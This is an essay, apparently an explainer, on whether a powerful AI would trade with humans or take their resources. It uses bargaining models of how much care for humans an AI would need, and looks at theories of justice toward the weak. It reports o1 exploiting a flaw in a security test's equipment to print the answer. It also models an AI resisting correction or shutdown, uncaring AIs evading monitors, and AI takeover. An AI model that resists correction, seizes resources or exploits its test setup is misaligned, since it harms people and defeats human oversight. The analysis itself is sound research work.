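Much of this applies to the grid experiments. Their unrelated goals are random numbers, and no designer has tried to make the AI considerate. Each square counts as a separate outcome, so dividing the same floor into more squares could change where POWER is highest. The AI has no scruples that could outweigh its goal, and it can't do anything catastrophic. The experiments therefore don't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They are better evidence for the weaker claim that an agent can make others worse off without seeking power over them. Thorstad's objection mostly doesn't affect this claim. In these worlds, the human loses out just because an AI with unrelated goals has more freedom to pursue them.

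Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to Thorstad's 2024 version. Tarsney defends only the premise that power is useful for most goals, and leaves open whether AI systems will have goals that lead them to seek it. He also considers the possibility that an AI might dislike seeking power, but argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. Thorstad would say that we do know something, since people will choose how to train the agent. They disagree mainly about how much to infer from that, and a theorem about random goals can't resolve this disagreement.

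Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, still cite instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power and protect themselves. Thorstad uses work that Goldstein co-wrote, on how well language models understand morality, to argue the other side. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a narrower criticism, denying that rational agents must try to preserve their goals. If that is right, an AI might be less inclined to preserve its goals than Omohundro and Bostrom expected, but it could still want resources for whatever goal it has at the time.

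The case for concern may also not require a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of agents would probably go to extremes, because a single sufficiently capable agent could be enough. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be ample reason to worry. Critics can fairly ask where any such probability comes from. But the comparison with bank robbery is less reassuring for a very capable agent, because a robber gains only a bank's worth of money, while an AI could gain nearly everything. Like the forester with the felling machine, the AI might also no longer be held back by a modest concern for others.

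## When would a stronger agent trade with a weaker one instead of taking what it has?

Agents that want the same resources can trade what they make instead of fighting over them. Economists have known for two centuries that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Some people see this as a reason to trust powerful AI systems.

### Trade, isolation and theft

Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each hold one plot of land. In a season, the strong agent can turn a plot into 100 computer chips, 100 meals or any mixture of the two. The weak agent gets only 1 chip or 4 meals from a plot. Each needs two meals and wants as many chips as it can get.

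The strong agent gives up one chip for every meal it makes, while the weak agent gives up only a quarter of a chip. Economists say the weak agent has a comparative advantage in meals, even though it is much worse at making them. If the weak agent makes only meals and sells two to the strong agent for half a chip each, both end up with more chips than they could have made alone.

| Arrangement | Strong agent has | Weak agent has |
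|---|---|---|
| No contact | 98 chips, 2 meals | ½ chip, 2 meals |
| Trade | 99 chips, 2 meals | 1 chip, 2 meals |
| The strong agent takes the weak agent's plot | 198 chips, 2 meals | nothing |

The law of comparative advantage implies that trade is better than isolation, which is true here, but not that trade is better than theft. The strong agent gains one chip a season by trading and a hundred by taking the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that David Ricardo's model of comparative advantage assumes that both parties own themselves and can choose to be left alone. A dictator who conquered a neighbouring country would still want to give each worker the job they were comparatively best at, but the workers might get nothing for their work.

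Whether the strong agent should try to take the land depends on what happens if it fails. If failure only ends the trade, the strong agent still makes 98 chips a season, so trying is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. If the weak agent would respond to a failed attempt by destroying half of those chips each season, the chance must be above about 34 percent.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with a wider gap. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a cat video, and an AI could make 500 videos with the same energy. The post concludes that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world would last only one day, the AI would try to take the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. This seems to leave out the trade the AI would lose. In the example, the AI uses 10 fewer joules to buy a video than to make one, so a hundred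 purchases save it enough energy for 50 videos. To make up for losing that, it would need about a one in a thousand chance of success, which is still very low.

Repeated dealings with the same partner don't help the weak agent much in these examples. A player who defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma loses the partner's future cooperation. A thief who takes land also loses the owner's future trade, but the land keeps producing.

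Countries rarely find conquest this attractive. As the same post notes, most of a country's value lies in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which the invader would have to rebuild. The post also notes that hardly any country is better than another at everything.

### What the weaker agent has to sell

People who doubt that an AI would bother to trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, and that people don't trade with them because they can't tell the ants what to do or that they would be paid for it. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, or perhaps $5 with enough extra to attract them away from foraging. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an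 hour. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The comparison fails for AI systems because they can talk to people.

This is a good correction, but talking to the ants is only part of the work of trading with them. Someone also has to check what they've done and deal with any that wander into the kitchen. Ten minutes of a cleaner's time each day would cost nearly $6, which would more than double the price. People would be much easier to trade with than ants because they can read a contract and remember a promise. But for an AI that thinks far faster than people, explaining a job to them might still take longer than doing it.

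Grace also observes that it can be worth giving something even to a creature with no skills so that it moves out of the way. People might put a plate of honey in the garden if all the ants would leave the house in return. But they would make this trade only because getting rid of ants takes some effort, which gives the ants some leverage.

A seller also has to be cheaper than the alternatives. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares trading with a superintelligence to selling a cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault may value the cookie at more than $77, but he can buy one elsewhere for less. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, though perhaps long after they become very powerful. Once they can, people would be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

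Horses are a better comparison than ants because people could communicate with them well enough to get a lot of work out of them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how often people wrongly predicted that machines would replace horses. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but passengers and goods still had to reach the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Later engines could do nearly all of a horse's jobs, and by 1960 the United States had 85 percent fewer horses than at the peak.

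Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. In the same post's example, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer who has both should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. Human workers also have a minimum cost, since they have to eat. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some job at which they are least bad, but that job may not pay enough to live on.

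According to a note in the post, farmers often kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection, and only about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to inspected slaughterhouses. Affection seems to have helped the horses already alive, but farmers bred fewer to replace them.

Some very unequal partners stay together, as cells and their mitochondria have. Mohseni says this happens when the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls how it reproduces.

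### Treaties and battles

The history of the United States shows how trade can give way to force as one side grows stronger. That side's advantage was in numbers, weapons and organisation, not intelligence, so the example is evidence only about differences in power.

*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) describes how the early United States recognised Indigenous nations as sovereign and negotiated with them for land. During the nineteenth century, the courts, Congress, presidents and the army changed the rules to give settlers more land, and in 1871 the government stopped making treaties with Indigenous nations. Peoples who had been the tallest in the world, with some of the highest living standards, became some of the poorest in the country.

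In a 1994 paper, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney treated each dispute over land as a choice between raiding and trading. According to The American Conservative's account of their model, violence becomes more likely when fighting gets easier, for example because one side has better weapons, and bargaining becomes more likely when negotiating gets easier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* connects the change with the standing army that dates from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterward, they could rely on an army that other people paid for.

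Timing alone doesn't prove the army caused the change, because settlers also wanted more land. Carlos and colleagues find that land changed hands faster where more settlers lived in adjacent counties. They also warn that treaties ranged from mutually beneficial exchange to outright theft, so a count of treaties probably makes the early period look more like fair trade than it was.

### Bargaining with an AI that doesn't care

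In the example with the plots of land, the strong agent neither needs the weak one nor cares about it. Mohseni's model allows for both need and care. It divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and an AI, which gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI technology raises s. If s reaches 10, humans get the same payoff with only a tenth of the resources.

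The AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get enough to keep their labour and infrastructure going. If they get less than that minimum, its output falls to θκ(1 − x), where θ is its independence. Its payoff combines its own output with the human payoff, giving human welfare a weight of α:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × its output + α × human payoff

We can measure how well humans do against two standards. Their no-interaction baseline is what they had before AI, or 0.63. Their disagreement point is what they would have if bargaining failed, which could be lower because the AI might take their land and energy or outbid them for these. Suppose a failed bargain would leave them with half of what they had before, or 0.32. They would then be better off accepting any deal worth more than 0.32, and 4 percent of the resources is enough. Both sides could peacefully agree to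 such a deal, and humans would still be much worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

Suppose α is 0, so the AI doesn't care about humans. It produces κ(1 − x) with human cooperation and θκ without it, so whatever its capability κ, it gains from cooperating only if x, the share left to humans, is less than 1 − θ. Humans need a tenth of the resources to stay at their baseline. If a tenth is also enough to keep them working, exchange alone can keep them at their baseline only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.9. An AI with an independence of 0.5 might leave them up to half of the resources, but one with an independence of 0.95 would leave at most a twentieth.

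This also shows a gap in the argument that comparative advantage will keep people in work. In the model, humans have something useful to contribute when the AI's independence is below 1, but they need it to be below 0.9. If several AIs compete to work with humans, they will bid up the human share, but never beyond 1 − θ.

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can destroy some of the AI's output when bargaining fails. If they can destroy a fraction γ of its full output, the most it will leave them rises to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would therefore leave them their tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it makes. Destroying 5 units would take away half the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only half a percent of the output of an AI with a capability of 1,000. If only this kind of leverage protects humans, the relationship is a truce, since the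 AI would be better off if they didn't exist.

Humans may not get a good deal even while the AI needs them. An AI has more bargaining power if it is more patient, acts faster or is better at committing itself. In the extreme case, it gives humans only enough to keep them working, or to match what they would get if bargaining failed, whichever is more. If a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep them working, their payoff is about 0.39, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Similarly, factory owners have sometimes depended completely on their workers and still paid them very little.

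Mohseni proves that when the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power or becomes able to do humans more harm, the human share never rises, so the care humans need from the AI never falls. In a test of 16,384 combinations of settings, some division of resources would have left both sides above their baselines in 62 percent of cases, but an uncaring AI's actual bargain with humans did so in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, so they aren't real-world probabilities.

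### How much care would be enough?

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't make it lose anything, only its care for them can keep them at their baseline. (The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also hopes AI will care about humans.) An AI that leaves humans a tenth of the resources gives up 0.1κ of its output to secure a human payoff of 0.63. As with the forester and the birds, it weights the two before comparing them, so α must exceed 0.1κ ÷ (0.1κ + 0.63). This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. Mohseni also gives an exact requirement for an AI with all the bargaining power.

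| Capability κ | Care needed, lower bound | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

So an AI that put 90 percent of the weight on human welfare would be safe at a capability of 10 but not at 100. This alarming result depends on the assumption that, as the AI becomes more capable, each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it, without limit, relative to that unit's value to humans. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. An AI that valued its millionth paperclip as much as its first would fit this description.

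Suppose instead that the AI measures its output as a share of the most it could ever make. If it could make a trillion paperclips, losing a billion would count as a loss of only 0.1%. We can represent this in Mohseni's formula by setting κ to 1. We calculated the results below from the formula, and they don't appear in the paper.

| How the AI values its output | Resources humans need | Care needed, lower bound |
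|---|---|---|
| By amount, at capability 1,000 | a tenth | 0.994 |
| By amount, at capability 1,000 | a thousandth | 0.61 |
| By amount, at capability 1 million | a thousandth | 0.999 |
| As a share of its maximum | a tenth | 0.14 |
| As a share of its maximum | a thousandth | 0.002 |

The required weight falls from nearly 1 to almost nothing, even though the AI is no weaker and humans have no more leverage. If the AI values its output by amount, humans benefit from needing fewer resources only until the AI's capability catches up. If human needs kept shrinking as fast as the AI's capability grew, the required weight for an AI with all the bargaining power would stay at about 0.73. Mohseni doubts that human needs could shrink forever, because people need some land, food and energy whatever technology they have.

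Mohseni repeated the test of settings with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. When independence, bargaining power and the harm the AI could do were all high, the median required weight was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for insatiable goals. No setting required a weight of 0.9 or more.

We can't tell from the model which kind of goal a real AI would have. The question is roughly whether an AI that learned to weigh people against its work while it was weak would keep the same exchange rate once it was strong. Someone who would give up a day's wages to save a stranger usually doesn't become a thousand times less willing after getting a thousand times richer. But people's goals mostly have diminishing returns, and an AI's might not.

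### Slight kindness

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued about whether a very small amount of kindness would be enough to save humanity. Christiano argues that a superintelligence would probably spare people if it cared about them even slightly, because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. He also thinks an AI might well care that much. Soares thinks the right sort of kindness is unlikely to arise by accident in any amount.

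In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, the same fraction that $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. If humans needed only this sunlight and the AI measured its output as a share of the maximum, Mohseni's formula implies that a weight of roughly one part in a billion would be enough, even if the AI had all the bargaining power.

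Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue the opposite. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich, and a superintelligence that doesn't care about people won't spare them sunlight just because the sun is big. This is correct, and Christiano can accept it. The size of the solar system matters only if the superintelligence cares about people at least slightly. It then matters a great deal, because giving people a weight of even one part in a billion leads to a completely different outcome from giving them none.

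The AI also has to put its small weight on the right thing. Mohseni considers an AI that cares about a stand-in, such as reported satisfaction, that only partly tracks human welfare. If a tenth of the stand-in varies with welfare and the rest never changes, a weight of 0.002 on the stand-in works like a weight of 0.0002 on welfare itself. Humans would then need about ten times as much care from the AI, which may be acceptable when the requirement is tiny.

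But Soares's more serious worry is that an AI with a faint wish for happy, humanlike minds might need fewer resources to make new ones than to keep eight billion people alive. The model doesn't include this possibility because the part of the stand-in that doesn't track human welfare is a constant, so the AI can't increase it by replacing anyone. A slight preference for humanlike minds might therefore not protect people in the way that slight kindness toward them could.

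### Goals that an AI can satisfy

Mohseni reports Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm people who mainly want to consume things, because satisfying them would take few resources. Mohseni agrees about such people and accepts that humans would keep their baseline if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have.

However, people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and Mohseni adds this wish to the model. The AI values its own goal, so it has a reason to resist correction even if the goal is limited. The better the controls work, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept them. If humans give control a weight of c and full control would let them correct the AI with probability ρ, an AI with all the bargaining power must care about them by at least ρg ÷ (ρg + c), where g is how much of its goal it has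 achieved. If c is 0.5 and the goal is fully achieved, the minimum is about 0.17 when correction works a tenth of the time and 0.64 when it works nine times in ten.

An AI might therefore leave people plenty to eat and still refuse to let them switch it off. Many people would gladly accept this over extinction.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies will build systems with modest goals. A company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would consider the project a failure and build another AI. The most profitable systems solve hard problems, and training on hard problems makes them persistent. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a flaw in the test equipment, and restarted the program with a command that printed the answer.

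o1 was persistent in this example, but its goal could be satisfied, and it stopped once it had the one answer it needed. A chess program competes for every pawn but doesn't try to play more games. Yudkowsky's better argument is that an AI might have a hundred goals, and if a little more energy would always help with even one of them, the AI would have some reason to take all the sunlight. Even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. Barnett's hope therefore requires every powerful AI either to have only goals that can be fully satisfied, or to care about people enough to outweigh the goals that can't.

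### Promises to a side that is losing power

Even if humans get good terms while they still have leverage, a stronger AI could later demand new ones. Mohseni models this as bargaining over two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition to more capable AI and keep their present deal, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They will halt if they expect the later deal to be worse, even if some later deal would have been better for both sides. A promise the AI couldn't break would keep both sides from losing that better deal.

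In a worked example, Mohseni raises the AI's capability from 2 to 100 between the periods and tries many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. When the AI doesn't care about humans, they wastefully halt progress in 65 percent of these combinations. Moderate care, with a weight of 0.8, raises the figure to 86 percent, because the AI gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. The figure falls to 43 percent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

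AIs that don't care about humans could also outcompete those that do. Suppose caring AIs leave humans a tenth of the resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch an uncaring AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The uncaring AIs spread if σq is less than a tenth. If monitors catch half of them and take half of what they have, σq is 0.25 and the uncaring AIs die out. If monitors catch only one in ten and still take half, σq is 0.05 and the uncaring AIs take over.

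If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as uncaring AIs become more common. Starting from the same 0.25, if humans need a tenth of the resources, uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 60 percent, of the population. If humans needed only a thousandth, this tipping point would be 99.6 percent. Even without monitors, uncaring AIs that began at 1 percent of the population would need about 46 units of the model's time to reach half if humans needed a tenth of the resources, and about 4,600 if they needed a thousandth. So care that takes fewer resources is easier to preserve as well as easier to get. Real competition could be harsher, since an uncaring AI could also steal from a caring one.

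### Who holds the leverage?

So far we have assumed that humans bargain as one party. But if an AI needs a product that several groups of people can supply, they will undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. The AI may depend completely on human work even if no particular human has leverage over it. To get a better price, the suppliers would have to act together, or one group would have to control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

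In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that an AI needs. This group stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care to have a weight of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. Most of this difference comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the group in both respects, they would need no care at an independence of 0.5. The assumptions seem fairly realistic for people who can easily replace one another at work. If so, keeping chips and data centres under human control protects the people who have that control, and everyone else depends on how those people treat them.

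### Property and contracts for AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property and make contracts. An AI that can own nothing has little to gain from honest trade, because people can take whatever it earns. With these rights, it could expect to profit from repeated trade with humans, and attacking them would put those profits at risk.

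This proposal may work well for systems that still need people. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from it. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, they write that such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in trying to destroy them. Mohseni adds that the gains from trade disappear as the AI becomes independent, so the prospect of losing them no longer deters it. The proposal could fail even before those gains disappear, because the strong agent in the example of the plots of land still profits from trade but would profit far more from owning the land.

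The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law will protect people even if AI systems don't share their values. On this view, humans could live on income from what they own, as retired people do even though their younger neighbours could overpower them. But somebody has to enforce the law, and if humans no longer can, it has to be another AI. That AI must then care about people or the law, or have some constraint built into it.

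AI systems might also want property law for their own dealings and hesitate to weaken it by robbing people. This would protect people only if the AI systems thought the same law had to cover everyone. Carlos and colleagues show that the United States developed strong property rights for settlers while increasingly disregarding those of Indigenous nations.

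## Do the strong owe justice to those who cannot resist them?

Most people today think the United States wronged Indigenous nations when it took their land, and that being strong enough to take it was no excuse. That judgment is hard to explain under one old tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people owe one another justice because each can help or harm the others. This suggests that they owe none to anyone who can do neither.

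### Hobbes on equal strength

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. Hobbes thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, which people gain at about the same rate. As further evidence, he notes that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

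Hobbes argues that equality first leads to conflict. Two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. But nobody can be safe for long this way, so everyone also has a reason to seek peace. Hobbes concludes that each person should give up the right to take whatever they like, provided that others do the same, since anyone who gave it up alone would be left open to attack.

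An agent that nobody could harm would have no such reason, and Hobbes accepts this. In a later chapter, he writes that people set up rulers by agreement only because nobody could win the position by force. A man of "power irresistible" would have no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes says God's right to afflict people likewise comes from his power, not from having created them.

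A superintelligence might have power that people couldn't resist. They couldn't out-plot it, and joining forces might not help. It would also gain experience faster than people do, since ten thousand copies that pooled what they learned would gain nearly two centuries of experience in a week. Hobbes leaves the weak one right they can never give up, the right to resist anyone who tries to kill them. He therefore wouldn't blame people for fighting a superintelligence that tried to kill them, but he gives the superintelligence no reason to stop trying.

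### Hume's creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage". But people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing, keeping their possessions only as long as people let them.

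Hume says this because he thinks of justice mainly as a set of rules about property, which people follow because everyone benefits. He expects the rules to lapse if goods become so plentiful that nobody needs to own them, or so scarce that people would starve if they obeyed the rules. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies rough equality of power as another condition for justice, implicit in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* and clearer in the *Enquiry*.

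Hume's creatures are like the birds in the forester's wood. People may care about them but don't owe it to them to respect their possessions. If people stop being kind, the creatures have no other claim on them.

Hume thinks humans really do stand in this relation to animals, but he is more doubtful about the human cases. He writes that Europeans in the Americas were tempted to imagine themselves this far above Indigenous peoples, and abandoned justice and even humanity in how they treated them. In many countries men were strong enough to deny women all property, but Hume thought women usually won a share of rights anyway through persuasion and charm. In both cases, it suited the stronger side to believe that the weaker one was helpless. A superintelligence might judge more accurately how helpless people are, but that wouldn't necessarily lead it to treat them better.

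### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to base morality on mutual advantage. He argues that even someone who cares only about their own goals has a reason to keep fair agreements with others who will keep them too.

Gauthier defines a side's relative concession as the fraction of its largest possible gain from a deal that it gives up. A fair deal makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the earlier example of the two plots of land, the strong agent makes 98 chips alone, the weak one makes 0.5, and trade adds 1.5 in total. Each could gain at most those 1.5 chips, which would bring the strong agent to 99.5 or the weak one to 2. If they end up with 98.75 and 1.25, each concedes half its possible gain, and any other division would make one of them concede more. So the weak agent gets half the gains from trade, despite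 being far less productive.

This depends on where the bargaining starts. Gauthier doesn't let either side count what it gained by making the other worse off as part of its starting position. He defends this with a story about slaveholders who realise that chains and overseers are expensive, so they offer to free their slaves in return for willing service. The deal seems to benefit everyone, but once freed, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Someone who wants willing cooperation therefore has to offer terms that don't rest on force.

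That is a good reason for a master who wants willing servants. But the strong agent with the plot of land gains 0.75 chips a season from fair trade and 100 from taking the weak agent's land. Gauthier admits that when the parties are unequal, one may benefit most by coercing the other, and that under his theory the coercer would have "no reason to refrain". He writes that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

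Gauthier's argument also works only if people are fairly good at reading one another. Suppose two cooperators who recognise each other get 2/3 each, people who don't cooperate get 1/3, a successful cheat gets 1 and the victim gets nothing. Let p be the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and q the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator. If half the population are cooperators, his formula implies that they do better than cheats only if p is more than three times q. So if cooperators recognise each other nine times in ten, cheats must fool them less than three times in ten. An agent whose motives people couldn't read would probably fool them much more often, so they might do better not to cooperate with it even if they had something to sell.

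### Justice for those who can't bargain

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that theories like Gauthier's conflate two questions: who makes the rules and whom they are for. If only those who can bargain make the rules, and they make them for one another, animals and people with severe disabilities must depend on charity.

Nussbaum starts instead from the dignity of each individual. She argues that everyone is entitled to a decent minimum of certain opportunities, such as good health, play and some control over their surroundings. (She calls these opportunities "capabilities", a different sense of the word from the one used here.) She extends the idea to other animals, with the opportunities depending on how each species lives. She also argues, against views like Hume's, that compassion isn't enough. Someone who abuses an animal wrongs it, she says, but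 one can feel compassion for a suffering animal without thinking that anyone has wronged it.

On Nussbaum's view, a superintelligence couldn't justify pushing people below the minimum by pointing out how much more it would achieve with their resources. But she deliberately leaves open what happens above the minimum. Her theory might permit something like Carlsmith's future, in which everyone has a secure backyard and everything else is turned into paperclips.

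T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases morality on what people can justify to one another. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any rule that allowed it. The strength of a person's objection depends on what the rule would do to them, not on whether they could retaliate. A slave can reasonably reject slavery even if only the master is armed. Scanlon also considers whether a trustee could object on behalf of creatures that can't argue for themselves. This would be a problem if people needed a trustee, since the agent that best understood their interests might also gain the most by overriding them.

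An agent with no moral concern would have a self-interested reason to follow Hobbes's or Gauthier's rules as long as the other side had leverage. It would have no reason to follow Nussbaum's or Scanlon's, unless moral realists are right that enough intelligence would reveal a reason to. If it expected to meet a stronger agent, it might have another self-interested reason to show restraint toward weaker ones.

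This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to persuade a superintelligence to be just. The theories that could persuade an indifferent superintelligence don't protect people who have lost their leverage. Nussbaum's and Scanlon's theories would still protect them, but only from an agent that already cares about justice. Nussbaum probably wouldn't mind this much, since she thinks people live together partly out of attachment to justice and to one another. Her theory is more useful for deciding what kind of agent to build than for negotiating with a badly built one.

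### Could a superintelligence matter more than a person?

Even a superintelligence that cares about justice might conclude that justice favours superintelligences. Most people think it is worse to kill a person than a dog, and many say this is because people can reason. If they are right, a being that surpassed people in reasoning as far as people surpass dogs might count for more than people do.

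Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, attributes to the philosopher Allen Buchanan the opposite view, that reasoning better doesn't raise a person's moral status, which is how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. Buchanan thinks a being reaches the threshold for the status of a person once it can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. That threshold would explain why clever people don't count for more than everyone else. Buchanan also asks what a higher status could add, since persons are already inviolable, and why nobody can describe what would qualify a being for it.

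Agar answers each point. A language school may put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class, but a much better student still belongs in the advanced one. Similarly, all humans might share one status, with a higher one above it. Inviolability might also come in degrees, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to save a town, but it might be wrong to sacrifice a being with higher status even to save that many people. Finally, Agar argues that anyone who really understood the kind of reasoning the higher status required could do that reasoning, and so would already have the status. People who lack it therefore shouldn't expect to be able to describe it.

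This shows at most that a higher status is possible. To argue that it is likely, Agar points to the ranks people already recognise. Rocks have no claim on anyone, animals have some, and persons have more. If there are already this many ranks, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if there were no rank above us.

The argument seems weaker than Agar suggests. A rock has no mind, so we have observed only one step between beings that count morally, from animals to persons. That step also brought a new ability, to give reasons and answer for them. Being better at an ability people already have may not be enough for another step.

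In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates this route to higher standing from two others. One is that a being might have an entirely new quality that people can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. If several different qualities make a being matter, there is no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. The other is that it might be unclear how many people a being should count as, for example if an AI splits into a hundred copies and later merges some of them.

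This last possibility could matter most in practice, because it doesn't require any being to rank above a person. If each copy of an AI counted as one person, 80 billion copies alongside 8 billion humans would make up about 91 percent of all persons. An impartial ruler might then give most of the world's resources to the copies.

Agar thinks people should defer to much cleverer beings about moral status, as long as those beings are sincere. He compares this to believing mathematicians who say that 0.999 recurring equals 1, even though it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians have nothing to gain from that result, and they can show their proof to anyone willing to learn it. A superintelligence that ranked itself above people would be judging its own case, as people do when they rank themselves above animals. People could avoid Agar's conclusion by giving up ranks and holding that every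 being that can suffer has the same status, but that would make experiments on monkeys much harder to defend. If they keep the ranking, they need some reason to think that no other being could rank above them.

### What a higher status would allow

Agar mainly worries about beings that outrank people and treat them exactly as they deserve. Today, researchers may not kill one person in an experiment to find a treatment for others. This might be because a person can reason, or because nobody ranks higher than people. Agar thinks the second explanation fits our other practices better, since people feed carrots to rabbits and run lethal experiments on monkeys to help human patients. If so, people would lose some of their protection as soon as higher beings existed. Those beings might use people, as their closest relatives, in medical research and offer them the resulting treatments last. Agar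 concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because nobody is obliged to create them and, if they never exist, they have no needs to put ahead of ours.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that higher status is possible, but not to Agar's conclusion. Monkeys are probably worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, and Agar's higher beings never mistreat anyone. A fairer comparison would be with a world where people treated animals only in ways they could justify. If morality required people to compensate animals generously, the animals in that world might be no worse off than if people did not exist.

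Douglas also argues that even uncompensated harm might be worth it. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world with every animal except people. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. The same could be true of adding beings above people. I find this hard to dismiss, though the observer has nothing to lose. If the animals could speak, they could object under Scanlon's test, and how much each of them stood to lose would matter.

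### A kind master

Even an AI that regarded people as its equals would trouble republican theorists, who object to anyone living under a master's power, even if the master is kind. As Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument, it wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and listen, because they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that stopped listening, as citizens can overthrow a government.

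Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free citizens can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping, even if some are much richer. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have reason to flatter it and keep their complaints to themselves. This would be a loss even if the AI never used its power against them.

Luck answers by imagining a future in which a friendly superintelligence gives people such luxury that they become corrupt and decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. The AI saves the aliens if it can act against human interests, and otherwise they die. Luck prefers the future in which the aliens are saved, and concludes that people should want to be as free as possible while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

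The story gives people a reason to want something that could stop them, but it doesn't show that this power should be beyond anyone's control. Police officers can stop a murderer, and courts can stop the police, but nobody would be able to stop a superintelligence. People would also have to judge whether it had interfered for the right reasons.

### When the weaker side can't judge the stronger

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this assumption on a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend the AI, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

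Central banks show how people normally control an expert body that knows more than they do.
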